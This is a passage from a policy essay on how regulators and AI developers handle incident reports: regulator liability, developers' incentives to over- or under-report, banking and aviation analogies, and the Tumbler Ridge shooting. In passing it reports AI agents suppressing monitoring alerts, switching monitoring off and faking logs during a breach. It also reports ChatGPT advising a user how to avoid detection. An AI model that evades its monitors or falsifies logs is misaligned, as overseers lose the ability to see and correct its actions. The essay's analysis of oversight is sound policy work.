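| Federal Tort Claims Act | Possible if a rule required staff to open it | Usually fails, because judging it involves a choice | Possible if a rule required a person to decide |
| US Constitution (*DeShaney*) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| California's mandatory-duty law | Possible, but hard to prove that reading it would have helped | Probably fails, because the office reviewed it | Depends on whether software can "review" a report |
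| English negligence (*Michael*) | Fails unless the authority had promised help | Same | Same |
| Right to life (*Osman*) | Possible if the authority ought to have known of the risk | Possible if the risk should have been obvious | Possible if the authority ought to have known |
| EU law (*Peter Paul*) | Fails unless the AI Act gives victims a personal right | Same | Same |

American law thus treats a regulator most harshly for the clerical failure of not opening a report that a rule required someone to open, and most leniently for bad judgement. It is less clear how the law would treat reports dismissed by software. Deciding to use software, and accepting that it will miss some true reports, looks like the kind of choice about resources that the discretionary-function exception protects. The regulator would lose that protection if its own manual required a person to approve each dismissal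 and nobody did.

*Osman* depends less on manuals. British judges have said that an authority cannot use inertia as an excuse when what it had been told should have made it look further. Arguably, an authority has been told what is in a report once the report reaches its computers, even if no person saw it.

### Would liability improve triage?

The case for liability starts with a sound argument about incentives. When an agency closes a true report, it saves an analyst's time, but the victim bears the loss. If the agency had to compensate the victim, it would have to weigh misses against review costs, as the cost rule for alarm thresholds requires.

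In the federal government, the payments mostly don't influence the people who run triage, though the argument assumes they do. A central Treasury fund pays nearly all large settlements, so the Parkland money did not come out of the FBI's budget. Victims also generally can't sue federal employees personally for negligence at work. A lawsuit can still embarrass an agency and force it to hand over records, but so can congressional hearings and inspectors general.

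Even an agency that feels the pressure has to respond by improving its triage instead of protecting itself. If officials are penalized for closing a true report but not for forwarding a false one, the safest policy for them is to forward everything, as the outside security firms in Alahmadi and colleagues' study tended to do. In the worked example, the police would get 1,000 false reports a day, and innocent users would be harmed. An agency could also protect itself by refusing a live feed of alerts or no longer reading reports from the public, since it is harder to blame for something it never received.

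Courts would also have to tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. After a disaster, a judge looks at a single report already knowing it was true, while the analyst saw it among a dozen false ones. The Parkland call was so detailed that this difference hardly matters, but a typical report about an AI agent would be much less clear.

There is little evidence about how strong these effects are. In *Michael*, Lord Toulson wrote for the majority that the only certain result of making the police liable would be the cost. The most defensible rule seems to be to make a regulator liable for failing to take a specific step, such as opening every report within a day, but not for an honest misjudgement. American federal law already comes close to this, but it gives agencies a reason to keep their manuals vague, because a precise instruction removes their protection. Congress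 could avoid that by writing the steps into the statute.

### Alternatives to lawsuits

A deadline for acknowledging reports is the simplest alternative. The EU's whistleblowing directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. California sets no similar deadlines for its own office, although SB 53, in a passage quoted by Kodama and Chen, requires large developers to update their internal whistleblowers monthly. An automatic reply can satisfy an acknowledgement rule without anyone reading the report, so it would be better to require a first assessment by a named person, within hours for reports that a developer marks as urgent. In its reply, the regulator should not promise help that may not come, both for the victim's sake and because such a promise can create liability.

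A duty to give reasons would correct the imbalance in the FRONTIER Act by making officials explain inaction too. For each report it closed, the regulator would record who decided, what they read and why they saw no need to act. Recording 1,000 closures a day at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, or the work of five or six of the 90 analysts. Officials in a hurry can write formulaic reasons, so somebody has to read a sample of them. Requiring investigators to name the independent record they had checked might have exposed the gap in the Madoff case.

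Published statistics would let outsiders see whether the regulator was keeping up. California's yearly figures should show how many reports the regulator received as well as how many it reviewed, how long each took to reach a person, how many were closed by software, and how many closed reports later proved true. These totals would reveal no trade secrets. They would show a backlog but not whether the regulator had judged the reports correctly, since it could open every report within an hour and still get the important ones wrong.

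An inspector general can find misjudgements because the office can read confidential files and question staff. We know so much about the SEC's mistakes because Kotz investigated them. But his investigation came after the money had gone, and an inspector general of an AI regulator would do more good by checking a random sample of closed reports every few months. The post's independence is also not guaranteed. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night.

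In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes settling the response in advance. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans with a public registry, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps, such as two agencies each expecting the other to warn a hospital. Participants that failed to act when their own trigger occurred could forfeit a bond.

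A bond would have little effect on a government agency, because the agency would be forfeiting taxpayers' money. A precise plan could also count as a mandatory instruction under *Berkovitz*, so an agency's lawyers might advise it to file a vague one. Mengesha concedes that AI incidents often lack clear boundaries, which makes it hard to write triggers for them. The plans would work best for events that are easy to recognise, such as an AI agent inside a hospital's network, where the regulator can settle months beforehand who will decide how to respond on a Friday night.

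## Over-reporting and under-reporting by developers

None of these duties would help the hospital if the developer never filed the Friday night report. Whether it files depends partly on money. Let *p* be the probability that an event is reportable, *q* the chance that somebody discovers the omission if the developer keeps quiet, *F* the penalty and *c* the cost of filing. Keeping quiet costs *p* × *q* × *F* on average, so a developer that considers only these costs files a report when

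*p* × *q* × *F* > *c*

Suppose *F* is $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, and *c* is $500. If every omission were discovered (*q* = 1), the developer would report any event with more than a 0.05% chance of being reportable. If only 1% were discovered, it would report only events with more than a 5% chance.

In the worked example, an unreviewed alert has a 0.09% chance of being true, which is above the first cut-off and far below the second. Under the same law, developers could therefore report all 100,090 alerts a day or none of them, depending on how likely they think they are to get caught.

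Penalties also differ between jurisdictions. New York can fine developers $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. Even if only 1% of omissions were discovered, such a company would want to report any event with more than about a one in 30,000 chance of being reportable. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the actual threshold would be higher, but a developer could still reasonably report an event to the EU and not to California.

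Developers have more reason to send every alert when filing is cheap. Suppose *q* is 1 and filing a report costs $500. Sending all 100,090 alerts without review then costs the developer about $50 million a day. Reviewing them first costs $14.5 million, made up of $5 million for review at $50 an alert, $0.5 million to file the 1,081 that pass, and $9 million in penalties for the nine true alerts that the review discards. But if software can file a report for $1, sending everything costs only $0.1 million. The developer saves money by skipping review if filing costs less than about $140 a report.

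### Lawsuits and bad publicity

Reporting a true event can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Let *L* be that loss when the developer reports the event itself, and *D* the loss when someone else exposes it. The developer then reports when

*p* × *q* × (*F* + *D*) > *c* + *p* × *L*

Suppose *L* is $20 million and *D* is $30 million, because a cover-up looks worse. With a $1 million fine, even a developer that is certain the event is reportable saves money by reporting it only if the chance of exposure is above about 65% (20 ÷ 31). A $10 million fine lowers that threshold only to 50% (20 ÷ 40).

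For a trivial event, *L* and *D* are close to zero, so the first formula applies and the developer may report on very slight suspicion. A single company could therefore send hundreds of reports about trivial events while hiding its worst incident. Companies do not decide by formula, and some employees will want to report whatever the consequences. Others may fear that a colleague will talk to a journalist, which amounts to a higher *q*.

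### Takáts and the boy who cried wolf

American banks must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office that makes them available to investigators. A bank risks a fine for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an innocent customer. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) modelled how the size of that fine affects what investigators learn.

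In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and learn whether it looks suspicious. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. Suppose 10% of transfers are illegal and the bank's monitoring is right 80% of the time. Then 26% of transfers look suspicious, and 31% of those are illegal, compared with 2.7% of the transfers that look innocent.

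If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor and reports nothing. With a moderate fine, it monitors and reports only the suspicious transfers, so 31% of its reports are true. If the fine is very high, the bank won't accept even a 2.7% risk, so it reports every transfer. Only 10% of its reports are then true, which is no better than picking transfers at random. Prosecutions rise with the fine at first and then fall back to where they would be if the bank reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for useless monitoring and filing.

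A moderate fine can work only if filing is expensive enough compared with monitoring. With these numbers, monitoring a transfer can cost at most 2.7 times as much as filing a report. If filing is any cheaper relative to monitoring, a fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. AI developers could run into this problem sooner than banks, because software can forward an alert for almost nothing.

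Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as the harm from money laundering rises. Governments investigate serious crimes harder, which raises the chance of exposing an omission, so an unchanged fine becomes a stronger threat. OpenAI reported the German-language wiki to the European Commission, though it may not have had to. This fits the pattern because officials were already watching the company closely, but one unnecessary report does not amount to widespread over-reporting.

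The evidence for the model is suggestive. Fines on American banks rose steeply around the turn of the century. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports regardless of suspicion. But investigators also had new priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts admits that the evidence is scattered.

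Italian data provide some evidence against this model. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to poor ones. This suggests that a regulator can get more reports without lowering their quality. It doesn't refute the model, because an inspection can make a bank improve its monitoring, while a larger fine may only frighten it.

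The model also assumes that the government learns nothing from a report except that the bank was suspicious. If an AI developer attached logs and an honest estimate of the probability that the event was reportable, the regulator could put the weak reports at the bottom of the queue. Excess reports would still take up staff time, but they would not keep the regulator from identifying the stronger ones.

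### Suspicious activity reports today

Suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, when they averaged about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Nobody knows what share of them investigators use. Law enforcement gives FinCEN only "limited data" on that use, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and is quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

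The nearest published figure is for a different form, the currency transaction report, which banks must file for cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not. Law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Congress and the Treasury have not changed the $10,000 threshold since 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports.

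Suspicious activity reports rarely start a case. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations that the tax service's criminal division opened in 2025 began with a bank filing, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank, estimates that the division carried out 2,631 investigations that year. These figures imply that about 275 investigations began with a suspicious activity report, or roughly one for every 17,000 reports.

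However, investigators mostly use the reports as an archive. They ran almost 64 million searches of FinCEN's data in 2025, and the FBI linked 39% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to bank filings. A report that nobody read when it arrived can become useful once its subject turns up in another case. An archive of AI alerts would probably become outdated faster, because developers replace their models within months. It would also carry the privacy risks of storing transcripts.

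Even the cost of filing is in dispute. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) estimates that each report takes 21.41 hours, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The institute lobbies for banks, so it has reason to favour a high figure. At $75 an hour, the two estimates come to about $1,600 and $150 a report, and the cut-off in the reporting formula would differ by the same factor of more than ten.

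In April 2026 the government proposed a rule to reduce the pressure on banks. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running the programme, and they would have to consult FinCEN first (FinCEN, 2026). The bank could direct more of its effort to higher-risk customers. This is close to what Takáts recommended, since it would lower the penalty a bank can expect for an honest omission. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

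### Amazon's training data

American platforms face fines of up to $1 million for knowingly failing to report child abuse images, but no fine for a mistaken report. The large number of reports Amazon sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 is roughly what the formula predicts when filing costs almost nothing.

Amazon's businesses together filed 64,195 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in 2024. In 2025, the company's scans of AI training data alone produced hundreds of thousands, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). An automatic tool compared the data with a database of known abuse images. Amazon said it had deliberately set a low threshold, which made a high percentage of the matches false.

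Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable" because they did not show where the images came from. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how news outlets wrongly presented the jump in AI-related reports as a wave of AI-generated abuse images, although Amazon says none of its reports involved any.

Incentives alone do not explain why Amazon filed so many reports. Google and OpenAI also scanned their training data under the same law, but The Star reports that companies other than Amazon filed only "a handful of reports" between them, with details that investigators could use. Amazon could have found its error rate within days by reviewing a sample of its matches before sending the rest.

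### What developers leave out

Under-reporting is harder to measure because it leaves no reports to count. A 2026 study looked for 307 AI incidents in companies' securities filings and found that the companies had disclosed seven of them, or 2.3%. Most of the omissions may have been lawful, since a company has to tell investors only what would matter to them, and a chatbot's mistake rarely moves a large company's share price. Even so, a regulator can't rely on investor disclosures to find out what developers have not reported.

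A developer can also avoid reporting without deciding to withhold a report, most simply by monitoring badly. American prosecutors found that TD Bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, unmonitored for about six years. The bank paid most of the $1.3 billion in penalties that FinCEN imposed in the 2025 fiscal year. Its case shows that a system can collect millions of reports and still miss an enormous failure. National Law Review's *FinCEN's April 1, 2026 NPRM (Notice of Proposed Rulemaking)* lists other ways banks have kept failures from regulators, such as overriding the monitoring system or suppressing staff concerns.

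AI monitoring can fail without anyone at the developer intending it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. To an outsider counting alerts, the resulting drop would have looked like an improvement.

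Developers can also delay a report by taking a long time to decide that an incident occurred. In New York the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer makes that determination, so a company can leave an alert marked "under investigation" for weeks without missing the deadline. The delay may be honest, because engineers who want to be certain can keep finding more logs to check. A law could limit the delay by also starting the 72 hours a fixed time after the first alert, such as seven days, whether or not the investigation has finished.

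A developer can also under-report by defining incidents narrowly. It can call an escape a "misconfiguration", treat 20 unauthorised actions as one event, or decide that an agent which broke into a system was merely completing its task too eagerly. Each of these descriptions might be defensible, and a fine for hiding incidents will not deter a company whose staff sincerely believe there was no incident.

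### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about conduct that harms the community, so Bonta did not need to show that OpenAI had broken SB 53's reporting rules. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, but no court has ruled on these claims.

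Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the number came from OpenAI, which had told his investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, the number OpenAI had made public was 27.

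OpenAI published technical findings and answered investigators' questions, and its own figures then appeared in a lawsuit against it. A lawyer at another AI company may see this as proof that disclosure is dangerous. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other states had also reacted to OpenAI's July disclosure. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

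But OpenAI could hardly have kept the breach secret. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and was investigating who was behind it, so *q* in the formula was already high. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused OpenAI of failing to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. If OpenAI had promptly published all 80 accounts, it would have been a less attractive target for a claim about misleading the public, though perhaps an easier one for a claim about unsafe testing.

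Developers can also be sued for under-reporting. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report the ChatGPT activity of the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The civil penalties could be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could also count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The larger risks for the company are the state's requests for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

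The breach was so serious and so public that the case is a poor test of whether disclosure invites liability. The 53 or more incidents that OpenAI had not published are more informative. If those incidents lead to penalties, developers will have a reason to investigate less thoroughly and write less down.

### Safe harbours and the aviation model

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone who meets certain conditions. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports of AI incidents. The best-known example comes from American aviation.

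In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

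Pilots, controllers and others now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection.

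Three features would transfer well to AI: a recipient with no power to punish, a short deadline, and an exception for deliberate wrongdoing. California's system lacks the first, since the Office of Emergency Services may pass developers' reports to other state agencies. Anonymity would not transfer, because so few companies build advanced models. The waiver would also protect developers less than it protects pilots. A pilot mostly fears losing a licence, which the FAA controls, but a developer also fears bad press and losing customers. If a safe harbour removed half of the $20 million loss in the earlier example, the developer would report a certain incident when the chance of exposure was above 32% instead of 65%. That is an improvement, but the developer still would not report if the true chance were 1%.

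A safe harbour can also cause over-reporting. Some pilots file a report after any doubtful flight as free insurance, and a developer could have software file one for every alert. The protection should therefore cover only reports that a person has reviewed and that include the relevant logs. It should also leave victims free to sue over the incident itself.

Takáts uses the same term for something different, a period in which banks with a good reporting record are not fined for failing to report. Those banks would then have less reason to over-report. An AI regulator that received only a few reports a week would be unwise to copy this.

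### Audits, fees and scores

Auditing unreported events raises *q* directly. Suppose a developer closes 10,000 alerts in a year without reporting them, and ten of them were reportable. An auditor who reads 1,000 of the closed alerts at random has a 10% chance of reading any given reportable one and a 65% chance of reading at least one. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery, the developer will report any alert that has more than a 0.5% chance of being reportable. At half an hour per alert, the audit takes 500 hours, or about 83 days' work for one analyst.

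The auditor has to choose the sample, and should compare some of the logs with independent network records, because the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked their logs. Closed alerts don't show what the monitor never flagged, so the audit should also include staged misbehaviour to test whether the monitor detects it. GovAI wants rules on which data developers must keep, because without them there may be nothing to audit, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. If victims could do that, developers would have much less hope that an attack would remain unexplained.

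A reporting fee changes the other side of the formula. Takáts argues that each extra report makes the others less useful, and that a fee would make banks take this into account. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so the fee would change behaviour without raising banks' total costs. In the worked example, a fee of $150 would be enough to make the developer review its alerts before sending them, even if filing was otherwise free.

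But a fee also discourages reports that the regulator wants. If every omission is discovered, a $5,000 fee raises the cut-off from 0.05% to 0.55%, which stops the over-reporting. If only 1% are discovered, it raises the cut-off from 5% to 55%, and the developer doesn't report events that are as likely as not to be reportable. A regulator should introduce fees only after audits have made it risky not to report, and should never charge members of the public.

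Quality scores are a milder penalty for bad reports. The regulator could publish the share of each developer's reports that included the necessary logs and the share that proved true. On its own, the second figure would reward under-reporting, because a developer could score 100% by filing one report a year that it was sure of. The regulator should publish it next to the number of reports that auditors found the developer had failed to file.

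Developers could also state the probability that each report is true, as weather forecasters do with rain. If a developer gives 1,000 reports a 2% chance each, about 20 should prove true. If 100 do, the developer has been playing down its incidents, and if only two do, it has been exaggerating. This check needs many reports with known outcomes, so it would suit a live feed better than today's handful of incidents.

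### Whistleblowers

Audits may not reveal that managers delayed an investigation on purpose or refused to pay for a better monitor, though employees often know. FinCEN has run a whistleblower programme since 2021, but it reports evaluating only 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year. It will not invite applications for awards until it finishes the rules it proposed in April 2026. The number may be low mainly because of the missing awards, rather than because few bank employees had something to report.

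Under the federal money-laundering law, a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation but pays no awards. Copying the federal scheme would change little, because SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would not exceed the federal minimum. Even without that minimum, the largest award for one violation would be $300,000, while a senior researcher at an AI company may own shares worth many times that and could lose a career by speaking out. A fixed award would match that risk better than a share of the fine, provided the regulator paid only for evidence it could check.

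## Who should set the thresholds

Fines, audits and whistleblower awards can only enforce a threshold that somebody has already chosen. The alarm threshold and the reporting threshold are separate choices, and different people can make them. For child abuse images, Congress decided what American platforms must report, but Amazon decided how readily its scanner would flag a file.

When a ChatGPT user seems to be planning violence, OpenAI makes both choices itself. In Canada, one of those decisions has led to a lawsuit and calls for new laws.

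### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* adds that some of them urged senior management to do so. OpenAI's test for referring a user to the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Management decided the account did not meet it, and the company banned the user instead.

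On February 10, 2026, the user killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She wounded at least 25 others and apparently shot herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

The monitor had raised a true alert on the user's first account more than seven months earlier, so a lower alarm threshold would have changed nothing there. OpenAI's reporting threshold kept that alert from reaching the police. But a lower reporting threshold would not have helped with her second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her on that account to avoid detection by calling her scenarios fictional.

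Federal ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on February 24 and said they were disappointed. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to them that OpenAI had changed its test "several months ago" on advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new test allows for users who pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, a means and a time. O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. She also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the company's automated systems.

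Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about exactly when it changed its test for referring accounts to police. If OpenAI loosened the test before the attack, applying it to recently banned accounts might have led to a referral in time. The government later asked for a review of old cases, and the AI minister's office says OpenAI has carried one out. Whoever changes a reporting threshold should also decide how far back to apply it.

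David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and asked for one national minimum. In September the province sued OpenAI in California. The province claims that the company could have prevented the shooting by following its own reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The courts have not ruled on this claim.

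### What Canada has proposed

The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and adopt protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that the bill was not yet law in late September, and ministers were still calling it a proposal in October.

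It is unclear whether the bill would set a threshold for telling the police. The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) reports that in October, months after the bill's introduction, Eby was still asking for a legal duty to report conversations about causing harm. His attorney general has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told CityNews that existing offences and the duties in C-34 would be enough.

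The bill would do less about misbehaving agents, because it covers publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship. The law firm Osler concludes in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* that an assistant restricted to a company's own staff probably falls outside the bill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a private test, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered them either.

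### How many other people would the police have visited?

After a killing, any threshold that would have caught the killer looks right in hindsight, so a fair test also has to count everyone else who would have been reported to the police under it. O'Leary's letter says that the new criteria would catch this account, but it doesn't say how many other accounts from June 2025 they would catch.

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a meeting that summer at which staff reviewed about ten cases. OpenAI had told the police about a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since.

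The Texas case looks at least as alarming as the Tumbler Ridge case does in public descriptions, so a test that caught the Tumbler Ridge case would very probably have caught the Texas one too. Sending the police to the teenager's home might still have been right, but his referral would count as a false alarm in statistics based on whether an attack followed.

OpenAI used to make about 15 to 30 police referrals a year, according to the same article. It made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate it would make over 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times as many as before. The looser test may not explain the whole rise, because ChatGPT's use may have grown and the two figures may count different things.

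If the extra referrals prevented one mass shooting a year, that would be about one for every 800 referrals. Some of the others would concern people planning lesser crimes, so not all of them would be mistakes. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not said how many led to arrests or how many conversations it reviewed to find them. It promises a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates.

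One case OpenAI cites involves a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Rijo writes that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so the police may have had to judge the conversation from one side.

A duty as broad as the one Eby wants could produce far more reports. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year contained violent scenes like those in the Tumbler Ridge case, and one belonged to a future killer. If the police spent six hours on each account, they would need 60,000 hours a year, the work of about 35 full-time officers. OpenAI's child-safety reports give some idea of the volume a legal duty can produce. The company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust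 & transparency*. By comparison, it makes just over two violence referrals a day.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. According to an FBI complaint, the attacker spent months discussing tactics and weapons on Discord with a man whom American prosecutors have charged with conspiracy to murder. A report from OpenAI might have led the police to those messages, or it might have led only to another visit that had no effect.

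Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, told BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) that OpenAI's high bar "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard, but that technology companies should be more open about their standards. Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that a private threshold leaves the public unable to tell whether the system works. Both ask for a threshold that outsiders can examine, not necessarily a lower one.

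Better information could also reduce both kinds of mistake. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist from someone planning a murder. He says a credible threat shows only in behaviour across several sessions. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its reviewers consider patterns over time. That requires reading more of each flagged person's conversations, so the gain in accuracy comes with some loss of privacy.

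### Five candidates

| Who sets it | What they know best | Main temptation | Time to revise | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the monitor scores real traffic | Hiding serious events | Hours | Customers, investors and, after harm, courts |
| Regulator | Its workload, and reports from all developers | Shortening its own queue, or avoiding blame | Months | Ministers and legislators |
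| Legislature | What trade-offs voters will accept | Reacting to the latest disaster | A year or more | Voters |
| Independent technical body | How to test a monitor | Pleasing its funders | Months or years | Its members or board |
| Several of them jointly | All of the above | Blaming one another | As slow as the slowest, if all must agree | Unclear unless each has a separate task |

Developers have the best claim to set the alarm threshold because a score is only meaningful for one version of one monitor. If a law required an alert at 0.7 and the developer retrained the monitor the next week, the same threshold might flag twice as many sessions or half as many. Only the developer could adjust the threshold the same day.

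Companies have a much weaker claim to set the reporting threshold, because a report can bring them lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI could reply that it loosened its own test before any law required it to, and that it kept the old one strict partly to protect users. It has said that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family, which is a legitimate concern. Mint reports that OpenAI's legal team argued for privacy while investigators wanted many more referrals. But OpenAI settled that dispute in private and won't say when the rule changed, so it cannot expect outsiders to trust the result.

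A regulator has to read the reports, so it knows how much work an extra thousand would add. It can also see if one developer reports an event that another ignores. But its own interests can bias its choice, since an overworked office may want a threshold that keeps its queue short, while one that has just missed a disaster may want to receive everything. A regulator also knows little about how a monitor's scores behave, though it doesn't need to if it sets limits on the results, such as how many true events the monitor must catch, and lets the developer choose the score that triggers an alert.

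The legislature has the strongest claim to decide which events count and who may learn about them. Experts can estimate how many innocent people the police would visit for each attack prevented, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide how many visits are acceptable. Elected representatives should make that choice, and voters can remove them for it.

Legislatures also act slowly and often in response to a single terrible case. The $10,000 reporting threshold for cash transactions in American banks dates from 1972. A sensible law would therefore state its purpose and the kinds of event it covers, and let a regulator adjust the figures within limits. Critics of delegation say this hands political choices to officials. The law can answer much of that objection by requiring the regulator to publish and explain each change, and by letting the legislature reverse it.

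**An independent technical body** would have expertise, and it would have no reports of its own to hide and none to read. TechCentral.ie reports that some people already propose this for police referrals. Their case is supported by a comparison with therapists from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Therapists must warn potential victims of credible threats, but they have licences, training in assessing threats and strict legal standards, and AI companies have no equivalent.

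However, such a body would need people who understand the monitors, and most of those people work for the developers or used to. It would also have no mandate to decide how much privacy to give up for safety. It is better suited to defining a false alarm and designing the tests, so that developers' figures are comparable.

Setting thresholds jointly works best if each body has a separate task, rather than a committee having to agree on everything. The legislature would define reportable events, the regulator would set limits on misses and false alarms, the technical body would write the tests, and the developer would choose the alarm score that meets these requirements. After a missed attack, each could blame another, but a public record of who made each decision would reduce that risk. No government seems to have tried the whole arrangement for AI, so the case for it is based on how well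 each task suits the body assigned to it rather than on results.

### Who decides now

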